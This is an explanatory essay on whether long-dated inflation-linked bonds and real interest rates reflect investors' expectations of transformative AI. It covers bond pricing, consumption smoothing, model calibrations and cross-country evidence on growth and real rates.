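# Long-duration bonds and real interest rates as bets on slow AI progress

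## How do long bonds and real interest rates work?

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell. The borrower, most often a government or a company, promises payments on set dates to whoever owns the bond at the time. Long bonds, which repay in ten years or more and usually in twenty to thirty, change a good deal in price when interest rates move, so they can serve as a bet on how soon artificial intelligence will transform the economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made the case for this bet on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, and then in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They argued that if investors expected AI to bring either explosive economic growth or human extinction within a few decades, long-term interest rates after inflation would be far higher than they were at the time.

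### Price and yield

Most bonds pay interest (the coupon) at regular intervals and return the sum borrowed (the principal) on a final date, the maturity. The coupon on an ordinary government bond is fixed, so the bond's price changes when interest rates elsewhere change. An *Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the US markets regulator, gives the example of a ten-year Treasury bond with a 3% coupon that costs $1,000. If new bonds pay 4% a year later, nobody will pay $1,000 for the old one, and its price drops to about $925. A buyer at that price earns 4% a year, partly from coupons and partly from the difference between the price and the $1,000 due at maturity. If rates had fallen to 2% instead, the same bond would have sold for about $1,082.

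That 4% is the bond's yield, the yearly return to a buyer who pays today's price and keeps the bond to maturity. Because the payments are fixed, the price determines the yield and vice versa, so rising yields mean falling bond prices.

### Nominal and real

The figures so far are in dollars, and a dollar will buy less in thirty years than it does now. A real interest rate is the nominal, or dollar, rate adjusted for inflation, so a bond that yields 5% while prices rise 3% a year has a real return of about 2%. Nobody knows what inflation will be over the next thirty years, so an economist who wants the real rate on an ordinary bond has to subtract an estimate of the inflation that investors expect. Chow and colleagues think most such estimates are too poor to rely on.

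They turn instead to bonds that already take account of inflation. The American kind goes by the name of TIPS, and U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)* page gives the terms. The government sells them for 5, 10 or 30 years and moves the principal up and down with consumer prices. The coupon rate stays put but applies to the adjusted principal. If a TIPS has a principal of $1,000 and a 2% coupon, and prices rise by 10%, the principal becomes $1,100 and the yearly interest goes from $20 to $22. At maturity the owner receives the adjusted principal or the original one, whichever is larger. The yield on a TIPS is therefore a real interest rate, or close to one. (Not exactly: Chow and colleagues concede that risk premiums, thin trading and some quirks of design all leave a mark on it.)

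Real yields can be negative. According to the same post, the British government sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021. At that yield, an inflation-adjusted payment of 100 in fifty years, with no coupons before then, costs about 337 today.

The reasons for expecting AI to move interest rates, faster growth and the risk of extinction, apply to real rates because they concern how much people will be able to consume. Someone who bets with nominal bonds is also betting on inflation.

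### Why thirty years is so different from ten

The cleanest case is a zero-coupon bond, which makes a single payment at maturity. If it pays 100 in $h$ years and its yearly yield is $y$, its price is

$$P = \frac{100}{(1+y)^h}.$$

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, use the same relation, solved for the yield, in their study of how bonds behave when AI companies release new models. Real bonds of this kind are possible, since the U.S. Treasury makes TIPS eligible for splitting into separate principal and interest pieces. Take one that pays 100, in today's purchasing power, thirty years from now, and set a ten-year one beside it:

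| Real yield | Price, thirty-year | Change from 2% | Price, ten-year | Change from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74 | +34% | 91 | +10% |
| 2% | 55 | | 82 | |
| 5% | 23 | −58% | 61 | −25% |

When yields rise from 2% to 5%, a thirty-year bond loses more than half its value and a ten-year bond loses a quarter. The thirty-year bond loses more because the extra three percentage points a year compound over thirty years instead of ten, and a new buyer can earn them only by paying a lower price at the start.

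A second reason to look at long maturities, and perhaps the more important one for AI, is that a bond's price is unaffected by the rates investors expect after it matures. The table assumes that the yield changes by the same amount at both maturities. Suppose instead that investors start to expect a transformation in the late 2030s, with real rates of 2% for the next ten years and 5% for the twenty after that. The ten-year bond's price does not change, because the bond repays before rates rise. The thirty-year bond drops from 55 to about 31, a loss of 44%. A bet on a transformation therefore needs a bond that will still be outstanding when it comes.

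Duration measures how sensitive a bond's price is to interest rates. *Brush Up on Bonds*, a guide from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, gives the rule of thumb that a bond with a duration of 10 loses about 10% of its price when rates rise by one percentage point and gains about 10% when they fall by one. A zero-coupon bond's duration is close to the number of years left until it matures, so the thirty-year bond has a duration of about 29 at a 2% yield.

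The rule works for small moves but fails badly for the large ones that the AI argument is about. Multiplying 29 by a three-point rise gives a loss of almost 90%, but the true loss is 58%. The rule always overstates the owner's losses and understates the gains. If rates rise one point from 2%, the owner of the thirty-year bond loses 25%, while a one-point fall earns 34%. Bond traders call this convexity, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their rough profit estimates for the bet leave it out.

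Duration is also shorter than maturity for any bond that pays coupons, since the owner gets part of the money back early. In February 2026 the US Treasury first sold a thirty-year TIPS with a coupon of 2.375% at a real yield of 2.473%, which works out to a price just under 98 per 100 of principal. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports that when the Treasury sold more of the same bond in August, buyers paid only 88.3. The half-point rise in yield lowered the price by about a tenth, which puts the duration near twenty years.

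TIPS protect an investor's payments against inflation, but not the bond's resale price against a rise in real yields. The principal of this bond had grown by about 3% by the end of August, but real yields had also risen. Tipswatch attributes most of that rise to the inflation shock from the war in Iran, along with heavy borrowing by governments and companies. Someone who bought the bond in February as a bet on slow AI progress would have had a large paper loss by August, even if investors' views on AI had not changed.

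### The term premium

A long-term bond's yield combines the short-term rates investors expect with a term premium, the extra yield they ask for holding the long bond. An investor with money to put away for ten years can buy a ten-year bond, or buy three-month bills and keep rolling them over. If the ten-year bond yields 4.5% and investors expect the bills to average 3.8% over the decade, the term premium is 0.7 percentage points.

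Nobody can observe either part directly. Ramaswamy, Searls and colleagues (2026), in *Term Funding Premium*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, cite two widely used models that put the ten-year premium near 70 and 65 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in spring 2026. The premium is usually explained as payment for the risk that rates will move against owners of long bonds, but Ramaswamy and colleagues think this is only part of it. The Treasury sells two-year notes whose interest floats with short-term rates. Buyers of these notes bear almost no interest-rate risk but still demand a little extra, and they seem to be charging for having their money tied up. For ten-year bonds, the paper finds a comparable spread of around 45 basis points, a large share of the premium.

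Changes in the term premium can move a long yield even when nobody has changed their forecast of interest rates or AI. The premium also slightly affects the expected return on a bet on AI. When it is positive, owners of long bonds earn it on average, and people betting against those bonds pay it.

### The bet

An investor bets against a bond by taking a short position, which means borrowing the bond, selling it, and buying it back later to return to the lender. The short seller gains the difference if the price falls in the meantime and loses it if the price rises. Some exchange-traded funds do the borrowing and selling for their customers, at a cost.

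The bet is about transformative AI, a term Chow and colleagues take from the writer Holden Karnofsky. He means AI with at least as profound an effect on the human trajectory as the agricultural or industrial revolution. They specify two cases: aligned transformative AI, which does what people want and pushes world economic growth above 30% a year, and unaligned AI, which causes human extinction. This bar is deliberately very high. Andrews and Farboodi set a lower one, a large and sustained effect on living standards, whether through consumption or existential risk. For bonds, it is more useful to define transformative AI broadly, as AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did or that could end humanity.

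A fast-AI world is a future in which transformative AI arrives sooner than investors now expect, and a slow-AI world is one in which it arrives later. If investors already expect no transformative AI before 2080, and none arrives before then, bond prices don't need to change. The owner of a long bond can profit from slow AI only to the extent that today's price already reflects the chance of fast AI.

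In an appendix to their post, Chow and colleagues explain why they use government bonds rather than shares in AI companies and chipmakers. A share price depends on both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them. Transformative AI could raise both, and it is unclear which effect on the price would be larger. Extinction would take shares to zero however good the technology was. The payment on a government bond is fixed in advance, so its price depends almost entirely on the discount rate. The price of the thirty-year real bond is in effect what investors will give up today for a guaranteed unit of consumption in thirty years, and they should give up less if they believe they will be either immensely rich or dead by then.

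If nearer AI means higher real interest rates, owning a long bond is a bet that AI will arrive late, and shorting one is a bet that it will arrive early. The owner is making this bet even if they never sell. The SEC and FINRA both tell savers that price swings matter little to an investor who holds a bond to maturity, and the payments do arrive as promised. But an investor who locks in a real 2% for thirty years will earn much less than a neighbour who keeps rolling over short-term bills if growth takes off and short-term real rates go to 5%. If AI is slow and those rates sink to 1%, the bondholder will earn more than the neighbour.

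Bond prices follow from yields by arithmetic, but every earlier step in the bet is disputed, starting with the claim that nearer AI raises real rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper with a model in which AI speeds growth enormously and the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields fell on average around major AI releases, the opposite of what the simple version of the bet implies. Investors also might not notice in time. Chow and colleagues lean towards trusting markets, but they allow that an unaligned AI might kill everyone before prices moved, so short sellers would make no profit even if they were right.

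## Why would transformative AI raise real interest rates?

People save more when they expect to be poorer in the future and less when they expect to be richer. Economists call this consumption smoothing, and the argument needs little other theory. *AGI and the EMH*, a forum post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published on 10 January 2023, applied the idea to AI. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect the information available to investors.) People who expect to be either immensely rich or dead by 2045 have little reason to save for that year. Real rates therefore have to rise to induce people to lend, as Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) explains.

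### The formula

Consider a household that can spend one more unit today or lend it for a year at a real rate $r$. The value of spending it today is the household's marginal utility, $u'(c_0)$, meaning the extra satisfaction from a little more consumption when it already consumes $c_0$. If the household lends, it gets $e^r$ units back next year. (The rate compounds continuously here, which keeps the algebra short. A rate of 3% on this basis is 3.05% a year in the ordinary way.)

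The household discounts those units for impatience, at a rate $\rho$, and for the chance that nobody will be alive to spend them. If $\delta$ is the yearly chance of extinction, and small, humanity survives the year with a probability of about $e^{-\delta}$. What a unit is worth next year also depends on $c_1$, the household's consumption by then. The household has no reason to change its plans when spending and lending are equally good:

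$$u'(c_0) = e^{r}\,e^{-\rho}\,e^{-\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[u'(c_1)\big].$$

This is the Euler equation, and almost every model of saving includes some version of it. If the left side were larger than the right, the household would spend more and lend less.

To get a number out of it, economists usually assume $u'(c) = c^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the household's dislike of uneven consumption. At $\gamma = 1$, doubling consumption halves the value of another unit; at $\gamma = 2$ it quarters it. Write $x = \ln(c_1/c_0)$ for the growth of log consumption, and the condition becomes

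$$e^{-r} = e^{-\rho-\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\gamma x}\big].$$

If $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $g$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $e^{-\gamma x}$ is $e^{-\gamma g + \frac{1}{2}\gamma^2\sigma^2}$. Taking logs gives

$$r = \rho + \delta + \gamma g - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\sigma^2.$$

In their 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues write $1/\sigma$ where this formula has $\gamma$. They introduce $\delta$ as the probability of death but use it as the probability of survival in their Euler equation.

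A household that expects to be richer can borrow against its future income, but the world as a whole cannot, because it has nobody to borrow from and cannot consume today what will be produced in 2045. Chow and colleagues take the simplest case, in which the path of total consumption is fixed. Only the interest rate can adjust, so it rises until people no longer want to borrow more than others will lend.

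### Abundance and extinction

Growth raises the real rate through the $\gamma g$ term. With impatience of 1%, $\gamma = 1$ and no uncertainty, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Chow and colleagues use these figures in their post, and point out that real rates in their data had never gone above 5%. At 30% growth, compounded continuously, consumption rises twentyfold in ten years. An extra unit of consumption is then worth a twentieth as much as it is now, so a lender who gives up a unit today wants at least twenty back.

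The figure of 31% depends heavily on $\gamma$. The 2023 paper mentions estimates that put $\gamma$ anywhere from 0.5 to 5. At the bottom of that range, 30% growth implies a real rate of 16%, and at the top 151%. (The top of the range also implies 11% in an ordinary economy growing at 2%, which nobody has seen, so it is hard to take at face value.)

A higher risk of extinction raises $\delta$, which raises the real rate one for one, whatever the value of $\gamma$. The post gives the extreme example of a 50% chance that humanity dies out within the year, with survivors' income unchanged. Anyone who borrows $10 at a real rate of 0% would expect to repay $5 on average, since there is an even chance that no one will be left to repay. Borrowing remains a bargain until the rate reaches 100%, when the expected repayment is $10.

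The argument holds only if the catastrophe would leave no survivors. If people expect a disaster that would leave survivors poor, they save more beforehand because extra consumption would be worth more afterwards, and real rates can fall.

The last term, $-\frac{1}{2}\gamma^2\sigma^2$, reflects precautionary saving. A bad year raises the value of an extra unit of consumption by more than an equally good year lowers it, so a wider spread of outcomes makes a guaranteed payment more attractive. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\sigma = 2\%$, the term lowers the real rate by 0.02 percentage points. With $\sigma = 20\%$, it lowers the rate by 2 points, and if $\gamma$ is also 3, by 18 points. AI could therefore raise expected growth and still leave the real rate unchanged or lower if it made investors uncertain enough about their own future consumption.

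### An arrival that may never come

No investor is certain that AI will bring 30% growth, and much of the uncertainty is about whether that growth will happen at all. The formula assumes a bell curve, which does not fit this kind of uncertainty, so it is better to return to the step before that assumption and average directly over the two cases, with and without the growth.

Keep impatience at 1%, $\gamma = 1$ and ordinary growth at 2%, with no uncertainty inside either case. With probability $p$, transformative AI arrives in year ten and growth jumps to 30% for good. Otherwise growth stays at 2%. The discount factor is today's price of a bond that pays one unit in thirty years. Without AI it is

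$$D_0 = e^{-(0.01 + 0.02)\times 30} = e^{-0.9} \approx 0.407.$$

With AI, log consumption grows by 0.2 in the first ten years and by 6 in the next twenty, so

$$D_1 = e^{-0.3 - 0.2 - 6} = e^{-6.5} \approx 0.0015.$$

The market price is the average of the two, $(1-p)D_0 + pD_1$, and the yield is minus its log, divided by thirty.

The yield is 3% with no chance of AI, 3.7% with a 20% chance, and 5.3% with a 50% chance. A 50% chance cuts the bond's price by about half, because today's buyer pays almost entirely for the case without AI. In the AI case the payment goes to people who have almost no use for it, so the second term in the bond's price is close to zero. The yield is therefore far below what average growth would imply. At a 50% chance, growth over the thirty years averages above 11% a year, and plugging that average into $r = \rho + \gamma g$ would give a yield of 12.3%.

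Even in the AI case the bond's value cannot fall below zero, so the price is never less than $(1-p)D_0$. That puts a ceiling on the yield:

$$y \;\le\; y_0 - \frac{\ln(1-p)}{30},$$

where $y_0$ is the yield with no chance of AI. The ceiling on the rise is 0.74 percentage points at a 20% chance and 2.31 points at 50%, and the example comes within about a hundredth of a point of both. Growth of 60% instead of 30% would therefore add almost nothing, and the choice of $\gamma$ matters much less than before. Halving $\gamma$ lowers the starting yield to 2%, but a 50% chance of AI still adds 2.1 points.

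Extinction in year ten would make the bond worthless in the AI case and bring the rise in its yield to the ceiling. Explosive growth in year ten would have almost the same effect on a thirty-year bond. The effects differ more when the transformation comes late. If it comes in year 29, only one year of fast growth remains before the bond repays, so a 50% chance of explosive growth raises the yield to only 3.4%, while a 50% chance of extinction that year still raises it to 5.3%.

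The bell-curve formula gives a thirty-year yield of −1.6% for the mean and variance of the 20% case, but the correct answer is 3.7%. A normal distribution this wide includes many outcomes in which people end up destitute, and these lower the yield the formula calculates. The 20% case has no such outcomes, because its worst outcome is ordinary growth. How far uncertainty about AI lowers real rates therefore depends much more on whether investors fear that AI could make them poorer than on how wide the range of forecasts is.

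### Why forward rates say more

A thirty-year yield averages interest rates over all thirty years, including the first ten, when rates in this example don't change. Periods can be separated using forward rates, the rates that today's bond prices imply for loans starting at later dates. For example, the rate for years ten to fifteen comes from comparing the prices of ten-year and fifteen-year bonds.

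| Chance of AI in year ten | Price of thirty-year bond (pays 100) | Thirty-year yield | Forward rate, years 10–15 | Forward rate, years 25–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.7 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 32.6 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 20.4 | 5.3% | 12.5% | 3.2% |
| 80% | 8.3 | 8.3% | 21.5% | 3.9% |

A 20% chance of transformation adds 0.7 points to the thirty-year yield, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of other factors. The American thirty-year real yield rose by about two points during 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. The forward rate for the five years after transformative AI arrives changes more clearly, more than doubling. It also indicates when the transformation is expected. The thirty-year yield can't show this, because slightly faster ordinary growth from now on would produce the same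 3.7%.

The last column returns to roughly 3% even though growth in the AI case is still 30% a year in year 25. This is because a bond is already close to worthless in that case by then. Investors therefore price both the 25-year and the 30-year bond as if AI had not arrived, and the difference between them reflects only ordinary growth.

Actual forward curves will have a less distinct hump than this one, because nobody knows what year transformative AI will arrive. If humanity faces the same small chance $h$ of extinction every year, the forward rate rises by $h$ at every maturity and there is no hump. Investors would have trouble telling a 2% yearly risk of extinction from a general increase in impatience. Term premiums add noise too. Still, someone who expects AI to transform the economy in, say, the late 2030s should look first at the forward rates for the years just after that.

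### The calibration with Cotra's timelines

In the 2023 post, Chow and colleagues spread the possible arrival of transformative AI over many years. They took their probabilities from Ajeya Cotra, who estimated when computers would match the processing power of the human brain and whose 2022 update gave 2040 as the median date for transformative AI. They smoothed her forecast into a 2% chance of arrival each year until 2030, then 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. They used a 15% chance that AI would be unaligned if it came, which was the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy. They assumed growth of 30% a year with aligned AI and 1.8% without transformative AI. Impatience was 1% and $\gamma$ was 1, as in the example above.

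In this model, the thirty-year real rate is 2.8% if there is no chance of transformative AI and 5.9% with Cotra's probabilities. Chow and colleagues then scaled the yearly probabilities to model earlier or later arrival. The table compares their results with the ceiling, calculated from the same yearly probabilities and compounded annually to match their figures.

| Assumed timeline | Chance of arrival within thirty years | Rise in thirty-year rate in their model | Ceiling on the rise |
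|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 16% | 0.5 points | 0.6 |
| 20% by 2043 | 31% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 64% | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 50% by 2032 | 88% | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| 50% by 2027 | 98% | 13.0 | 15.3 |

The results stay below the ceiling because AI sometimes arrives too late for aligned AI to make people rich before the bond repays. The post also reports that moving the chance of misalignment from 0% to 100% raises the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The increase is small because 6.3% is the ceiling, and early arrivals bring the rate most of the way there even with no chance of misalignment.

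Because either outcome would raise real interest rates, it should be possible to infer investors' AI timelines from bond yields without first settling how dangerous AI is, but it is hard to tell from yields which of the two outcomes investors expect.

Chow and colleagues also modeled a 20% chance that the economy would sink into permanent stagnation by 2053, which makes a safe payment in thirty years more valuable. With that risk included, Cotra's timeline raised the real interest rate by 2.1 percentage points instead of 3.1. So a moderate fear of bad economic times reduces the effect by about a third.

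The main weakness of the calibration is that it puts real interest rates too high. The model gives 2.8% without AI, while the actual thirty-year real yield at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. The paper describes this as a known failing of such simple models, notes that precautionary saving would lower the level, and recommends comparing the difference between scenarios instead. That seems fair if the factors missing from the model are the same in each scenario. But they could change once people expect transformative AI, and then the difference would be wrong too.

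### How the argument changed between versions

The 2023 post claimed that both explosive growth and existential risk would raise real rates "under every mainstream economic model". The November 2023 paper examines the models one by one and makes a slightly narrower claim about growth.

The link between growth and real interest rates holds in most of these models. For example, households that cannot insure themselves against losing their jobs save more, which lowers real rates, but in the benchmark case an extra percentage point of growth still raises rates by exactly the same amount. Models in which each generation lives for two periods give a similar result. The link also holds if households never think about AI, as long as the investors who set bond prices do.

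Chow and colleagues found two cases in which growth has no effect on real rates. People might care only about how much they consume compared with everyone else, so a boom that lifts everybody would leave each person wanting more as much as before. Or AI might bring so many new goods that extra spending stays just as valuable as people get richer. In both cases, extinction risk would still raise rates. The paper therefore says that growth raises real rates if it lowers the marginal utility of consumption. Chow and colleagues added the same caveat to their original post, according to a commenter in the forum discussion *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*. The commenter guessed that most investors who foresaw an AI boom in their own consumption would expect their marginal utility to fall.

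This condition matters more than the speed of the transition. Chow and colleagues argue that a slow takeoff and a sudden one have the same effect on a thirty-year yield, provided that consumption ends up high within the thirty years. They also argue that yields should rise even if only a few people gain. Investors influence bond prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so if a small elite expects to become extremely rich, its reluctance to save should dominate. This argument is convincing if the future winners already own much of the wealth and know that they will win. It is less convincing if most of today's bondholders think they might lose out.

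Chow and colleagues apply the argument to long-term rates because they expect high growth to cause high real rates over longer periods. Over a year or two, high real rates often go with low growth instead, because central banks raise rates to slow the economy while prices and wages are still adjusting.

By December 2024 the paper, whose earlier title referred to "asset pricing", was called *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. The earlier version had also discussed shares, land and commodities, and had stressed the use of interest rates to forecast when AI would arrive. The central claim is still that rapid growth and existential risk would each raise long-term real rates through consumption smoothing, which is how Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) summarise the 2026 version in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, a Brookings Institution working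 paper.

### Firms that want to borrow

Besides making households want to lend less, transformative AI could raise real rates by making firms want to borrow more. Suppose a data centre costs 100 and earns 5 a year after running costs and wear. A firm will borrow to build it at any real rate below 5%. If better AI raises the earnings to 8, the firm will pay up to 8%, and so will its competitors. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) predicts a rush of such investment, first in the inputs of advanced AI, such as semiconductors and electricity, and then in the production of nearly everything else.

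Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, holds a milder version of this view. In a February 2026 speech quoted by Christensen and Rudebusch, he said he expected AI to raise productivity for a long time, and with it businesses' demand for capital. Higher productivity had already led him to modestly raise his estimate of r*, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks have passed. But Stephen Miran, another governor at the time, and Kevin Warsh, now chair of the Federal Reserve, expect AI to hold down costs and so leave room for lower rates.

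Adding this effect to the consumption-smoothing formula would count it twice. Building a data centre requires someone to consume less today in return for more consumption later. In an economy that cannot borrow abroad, investment therefore makes consumption grow faster, and the formula already includes that growth in $\gamma g$. With impatience of 1%, $\gamma = 1$ and no uncertainty, households will finance projects that return 8% if their consumption then grows by 7% a year. Part of Barr's argument is itself consumption smoothing, since he also expected households to save less if they foresaw higher wages.

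Investment demand does change when rates rise. In the example where AI arrives in year ten, rates stayed the same for the first decade. But firms have to build data centres and power stations before the boom, so their borrowing can push up real rates before AI arrives. This channel also applies only to AI that firms expect to be profitable, because the prospect of extinction gives them no reason to invest.

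*What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) infers what AI companies believe from their capital spending. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, the paper's inputs are capital spending by the five largest cloud companies of about $380 billion in 2025, rising to an estimated $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. If the companies are investing rationally, average economic growth in the model rises from 2% to 7%, but the risk-free rate rises by only half a percentage point.

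With $\gamma = 1$ and no uncertainty, the formula would raise interest rates by five points for five extra points of growth. Based on Windfall Trust's account, the model's increase is probably smaller because consumers save heavily as a precaution, not knowing whether the next productivity boom will come. The model covers only the benefits of AI and leaves out extinction, so half a point may understate the whole effect. But the result shows how much precautionary saving can reduce the effect of growth on rates, which should make anyone betting on rates more cautious.

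### A race for wealth

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, gets much larger estimates by giving households a new reason to accumulate wealth. In his model, transformative AI takes over human work, and the income workers used to earn goes to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household's share of this automated labour depends on its wealth relative to other households when AI is invented.

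Households therefore save more to get rich first. The extra saving adds to the stock of capital, which lowers the rent that capital earns in production. Interest rates nevertheless rise, because households are cutting their consumption now, so an extra unit today is very valuable to them and they will give it up only for a high return. Capital earns them rent and also a larger stake in the AI economy. A loan has to make up for that stake with higher interest, at least if lending does not also earn the lender a stake.

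In Maresca's baseline, where AI labour goes to households in proportion to their wealth, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% when households don't compete for that labour. These rates apply before transformative AI exists and depend on how soon people expect it. If he is right, growing belief in transformative AI should raise short-term rates as well as distant forward rates, and someone watching only thirty-year yields could miss part of the effect.

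The result assumes that households that save more will get a larger share of the gains from AI. But governments might tax those gains and share them out, or a few companies might keep them however much everyone else had saved. In either case, an ordinary household would gain little by joining the race. Replying to comments on the forum version, *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, Maresca wrote that the race and the usual smoothing motive were probably both at work, and that his paper was meant to isolate the race. He added that if AI never came, households would still have built up more capital and would eventually consume more than if they had never raced.

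## Have real interest rates followed growth and mortality risk in the past?

If people save as the consumption-smoothing formula assumes, long-term real rates should have been higher when people expected faster growth or thought an early death more likely. Economists have a fair amount of data on growth, although they disagree about what it shows, and almost none on extinction.

### Real rates and the growth that followed

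In their 2023 post, Chow and colleagues first compared the real yield on inflation-linked government bonds at the end of each year with economic growth over the following ten, fifteen and twenty years. The ten-year data start in 1985 for the UK, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the US. The fifteen- and twenty-year data cover only the UK and the US. Higher yields were followed by faster growth at all three horizons. In a line fitted to the ten-year data, one extra percentage point on the real yield goes with roughly one extra point of annual growth. Based on yields at the end of 2022, the line predicts growth of 2.6% a year for the US, where the ten-year real yield was 1.6%, and 0.7% for the UK, where it was −0.2%.

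The plot contains far fewer independent observations than dots. The data end in 2022, so 2012 is the last year with a full decade of growth after it. That leaves about eighty ten-year observations, but most of them overlap, and there are only about ten separate decades across four economies that tend to boom and slump together. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this and did not run formal tests on the plot. They also point out that populations were ageing and growing more slowly over the same period. A shrinking workforce lowers GDP growth, and saving for long retirements lowers real rates, so the two could have fallen together even if nobody had smoothed consumption in response to growth.

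To get a longer history, Chow and colleagues compared nominal ten-year bond yields with nominal GDP growth in 39 countries, using data from as far back as 1954. The relationship was again positive, but neither measure is adjusted for inflation, so a country with persistently high inflation will score high on both whatever is happening to its real economy. The researchers consider this much weaker evidence.

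### Real rates and expected growth

The theory is about expected growth, which can differ a lot from actual growth. For their November 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues therefore used surveys by Consensus Economics, a firm that polls professional forecasters. The surveys cover 89 countries and include ten-year forecasts of GDP, consumption and inflation.

They measured real rates in two ways. For 14 countries they used yields on inflation-linked bonds. For a much larger group they subtracted forecasters' expected inflation from the nominal ten-year yield. In both cases they then subtracted an allowance for the risk of government default, based on the price of insurance against it.

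They then estimated how much real rates rise with expected growth, first in levels and then in changes:

$$\Delta r_{i,t} = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta \mathbb{E}_t(g_i) + \varepsilon_{i,t}.$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the real rate in country $i$ at the time of survey $t$, and $g_i$ is the growth forecasters expect there over ten years. If households behave as the formula assumes and nothing else moves both the real rate and expected growth, $\beta$ is an estimate of $\gamma$, households' dislike of uneven consumption. The table gives the estimates of $\beta$, with standard errors in brackets.

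| | Linked bonds, GDP growth | Linked bonds, consumption growth | Nominal less forecast inflation, GDP growth | Nominal less forecast inflation, consumption growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 (0.08) | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.19 (0.04) | 0.19 (0.04) |
| Change between surveys | 0.99 (0.26) | 0.50 (0.22) | 0.42 (0.12) | 0.23 (0.09) |
| Two-year change | 0.41 (0.15) | 0.44 (0.15) | 0.33 (0.16) | 0.28 (0.15) |
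| Five-year change | 0.40 (0.18) | 0.63 (0.14) | 0.89 (0.22) | 0.82 (0.21) |

All sixteen estimates are positive, and all but one are significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues put more trust in the estimates based on changes, because changes cancel out any constant error in measuring a country's real rate. Those twelve estimates average 0.53, so a rise of one percentage point in expected growth goes with a rise of about half a point in the real rate. Individual estimates are imprecise. For five-year changes in inflation-linked bond yields and expected GDP growth, the 95% range runs from about 0.05 to 0.75.

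Expected growth also explains little of the variation in real rates. It accounts for 1% to 10% in regressions on changes. In regressions on levels, it accounts for 21% to 27% with inflation-linked bonds, but only 1% with the larger sample.

The standard errors are probably too small. They allow for correlation between one country's rates from one survey to the next, but real rates also move together across countries. *International Yield Comovements*, a study of nominal and inflation-linked bonds in several countries, found that real rates are the main source of the correlation between countries' nominal yields. The fourteen countries therefore provide far fewer than fourteen independent tests. The regression, as written, also has no term for events that affect every country in the same year. If forecasters everywhere became gloomier about growth while ageing pushed real rates down everywhere,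 $\beta$ would be positive even if expected growth had no effect on rates.

The allowance for default also looks wrong. Chow and colleagues assume that bondholders recover 60% of their money after a default, and they subtract the yearly probability of default from the yield. If insurance costs 1% a year, that probability is about 2.5%. But investors who expect to lose only 40% of their money in a default need about 1% a year to compensate them, so the method subtracts too much. In the levels regressions, this would lower $\beta$ and weaken the result if the riskier countries are also the faster-growing ones. Chow and colleagues report that the results remain positive and significant when they subtract the cost of insurance instead.

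The November 2023 version of the paper included a plan to establish that growth expectations cause higher rates by using announcements of valuable new patents, which should raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates. That section was still marked as in progress. The abstract of the December 2024 version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, again claims a causal effect and cites cross-country data on real rates and growth expectations as evidence. The regressions in the table are consistent with a causal effect but cannot establish one.

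### Why other studies found no link

Studies of longer periods have mostly been unfavourable to the theory. In 2016 James Hamilton and colleagues found only a tenuous link between American growth and the real federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the Federal Reserve controls. In 2019 Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West, using American data that mostly start in 1890, reported that real rates were related to the population's age structure as expected, but were not positively related to productivity growth.

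In data on 19 countries from 1870 onwards, Claudio Borio and colleagues (2017) found the expected relationships in some periods, particularly the latest thirty years, but not over the whole sample. This is a problem for Chow and colleagues, whose data come almost entirely from those later decades. Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2022; final version 2024) studied long-maturity bonds over centuries and concluded that real rates had followed a long downward trend, which neither productivity nor demographics convincingly explained.

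Differences in maturity could explain some of the disagreement. High short-term real rates often coincide with low growth because central banks raise rates to slow the economy. This is a reasonable objection to evidence from the federal funds rate, but it doesn't apply to the work of Rogoff and colleagues, who studied long-maturity rates.

Chow and colleagues put more weight on how these studies measure expected inflation. Inflation-linked bonds are too recent for a long history, so researchers usually predict inflation from its own past and subtract the prediction from nominal yields. Chow and colleagues make this criticism of Lunsford and West, of Borio and colleagues and of Schmelzing's earlier archival work. Their example is September 2023, when American inflation had been 3.7% over the previous year but was falling fast, and professional forecasters expected 2.7%. Someone who used the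 past figure would have put the real rate a full point too low. (Models of this kind usually pull the forecast part of the way back towards average inflation, so the actual error would tend to be smaller.)

An error of one point is large because, at the average estimate of 0.53, expected growth would have to change by almost two points to move the real rate as much. Better measurement has changed conclusions elsewhere in this field. *International Yield Comovements* used inflation-linked bonds and found, contrary to earlier work, that real rates rather than inflation account for most of the movement in nominal yields.

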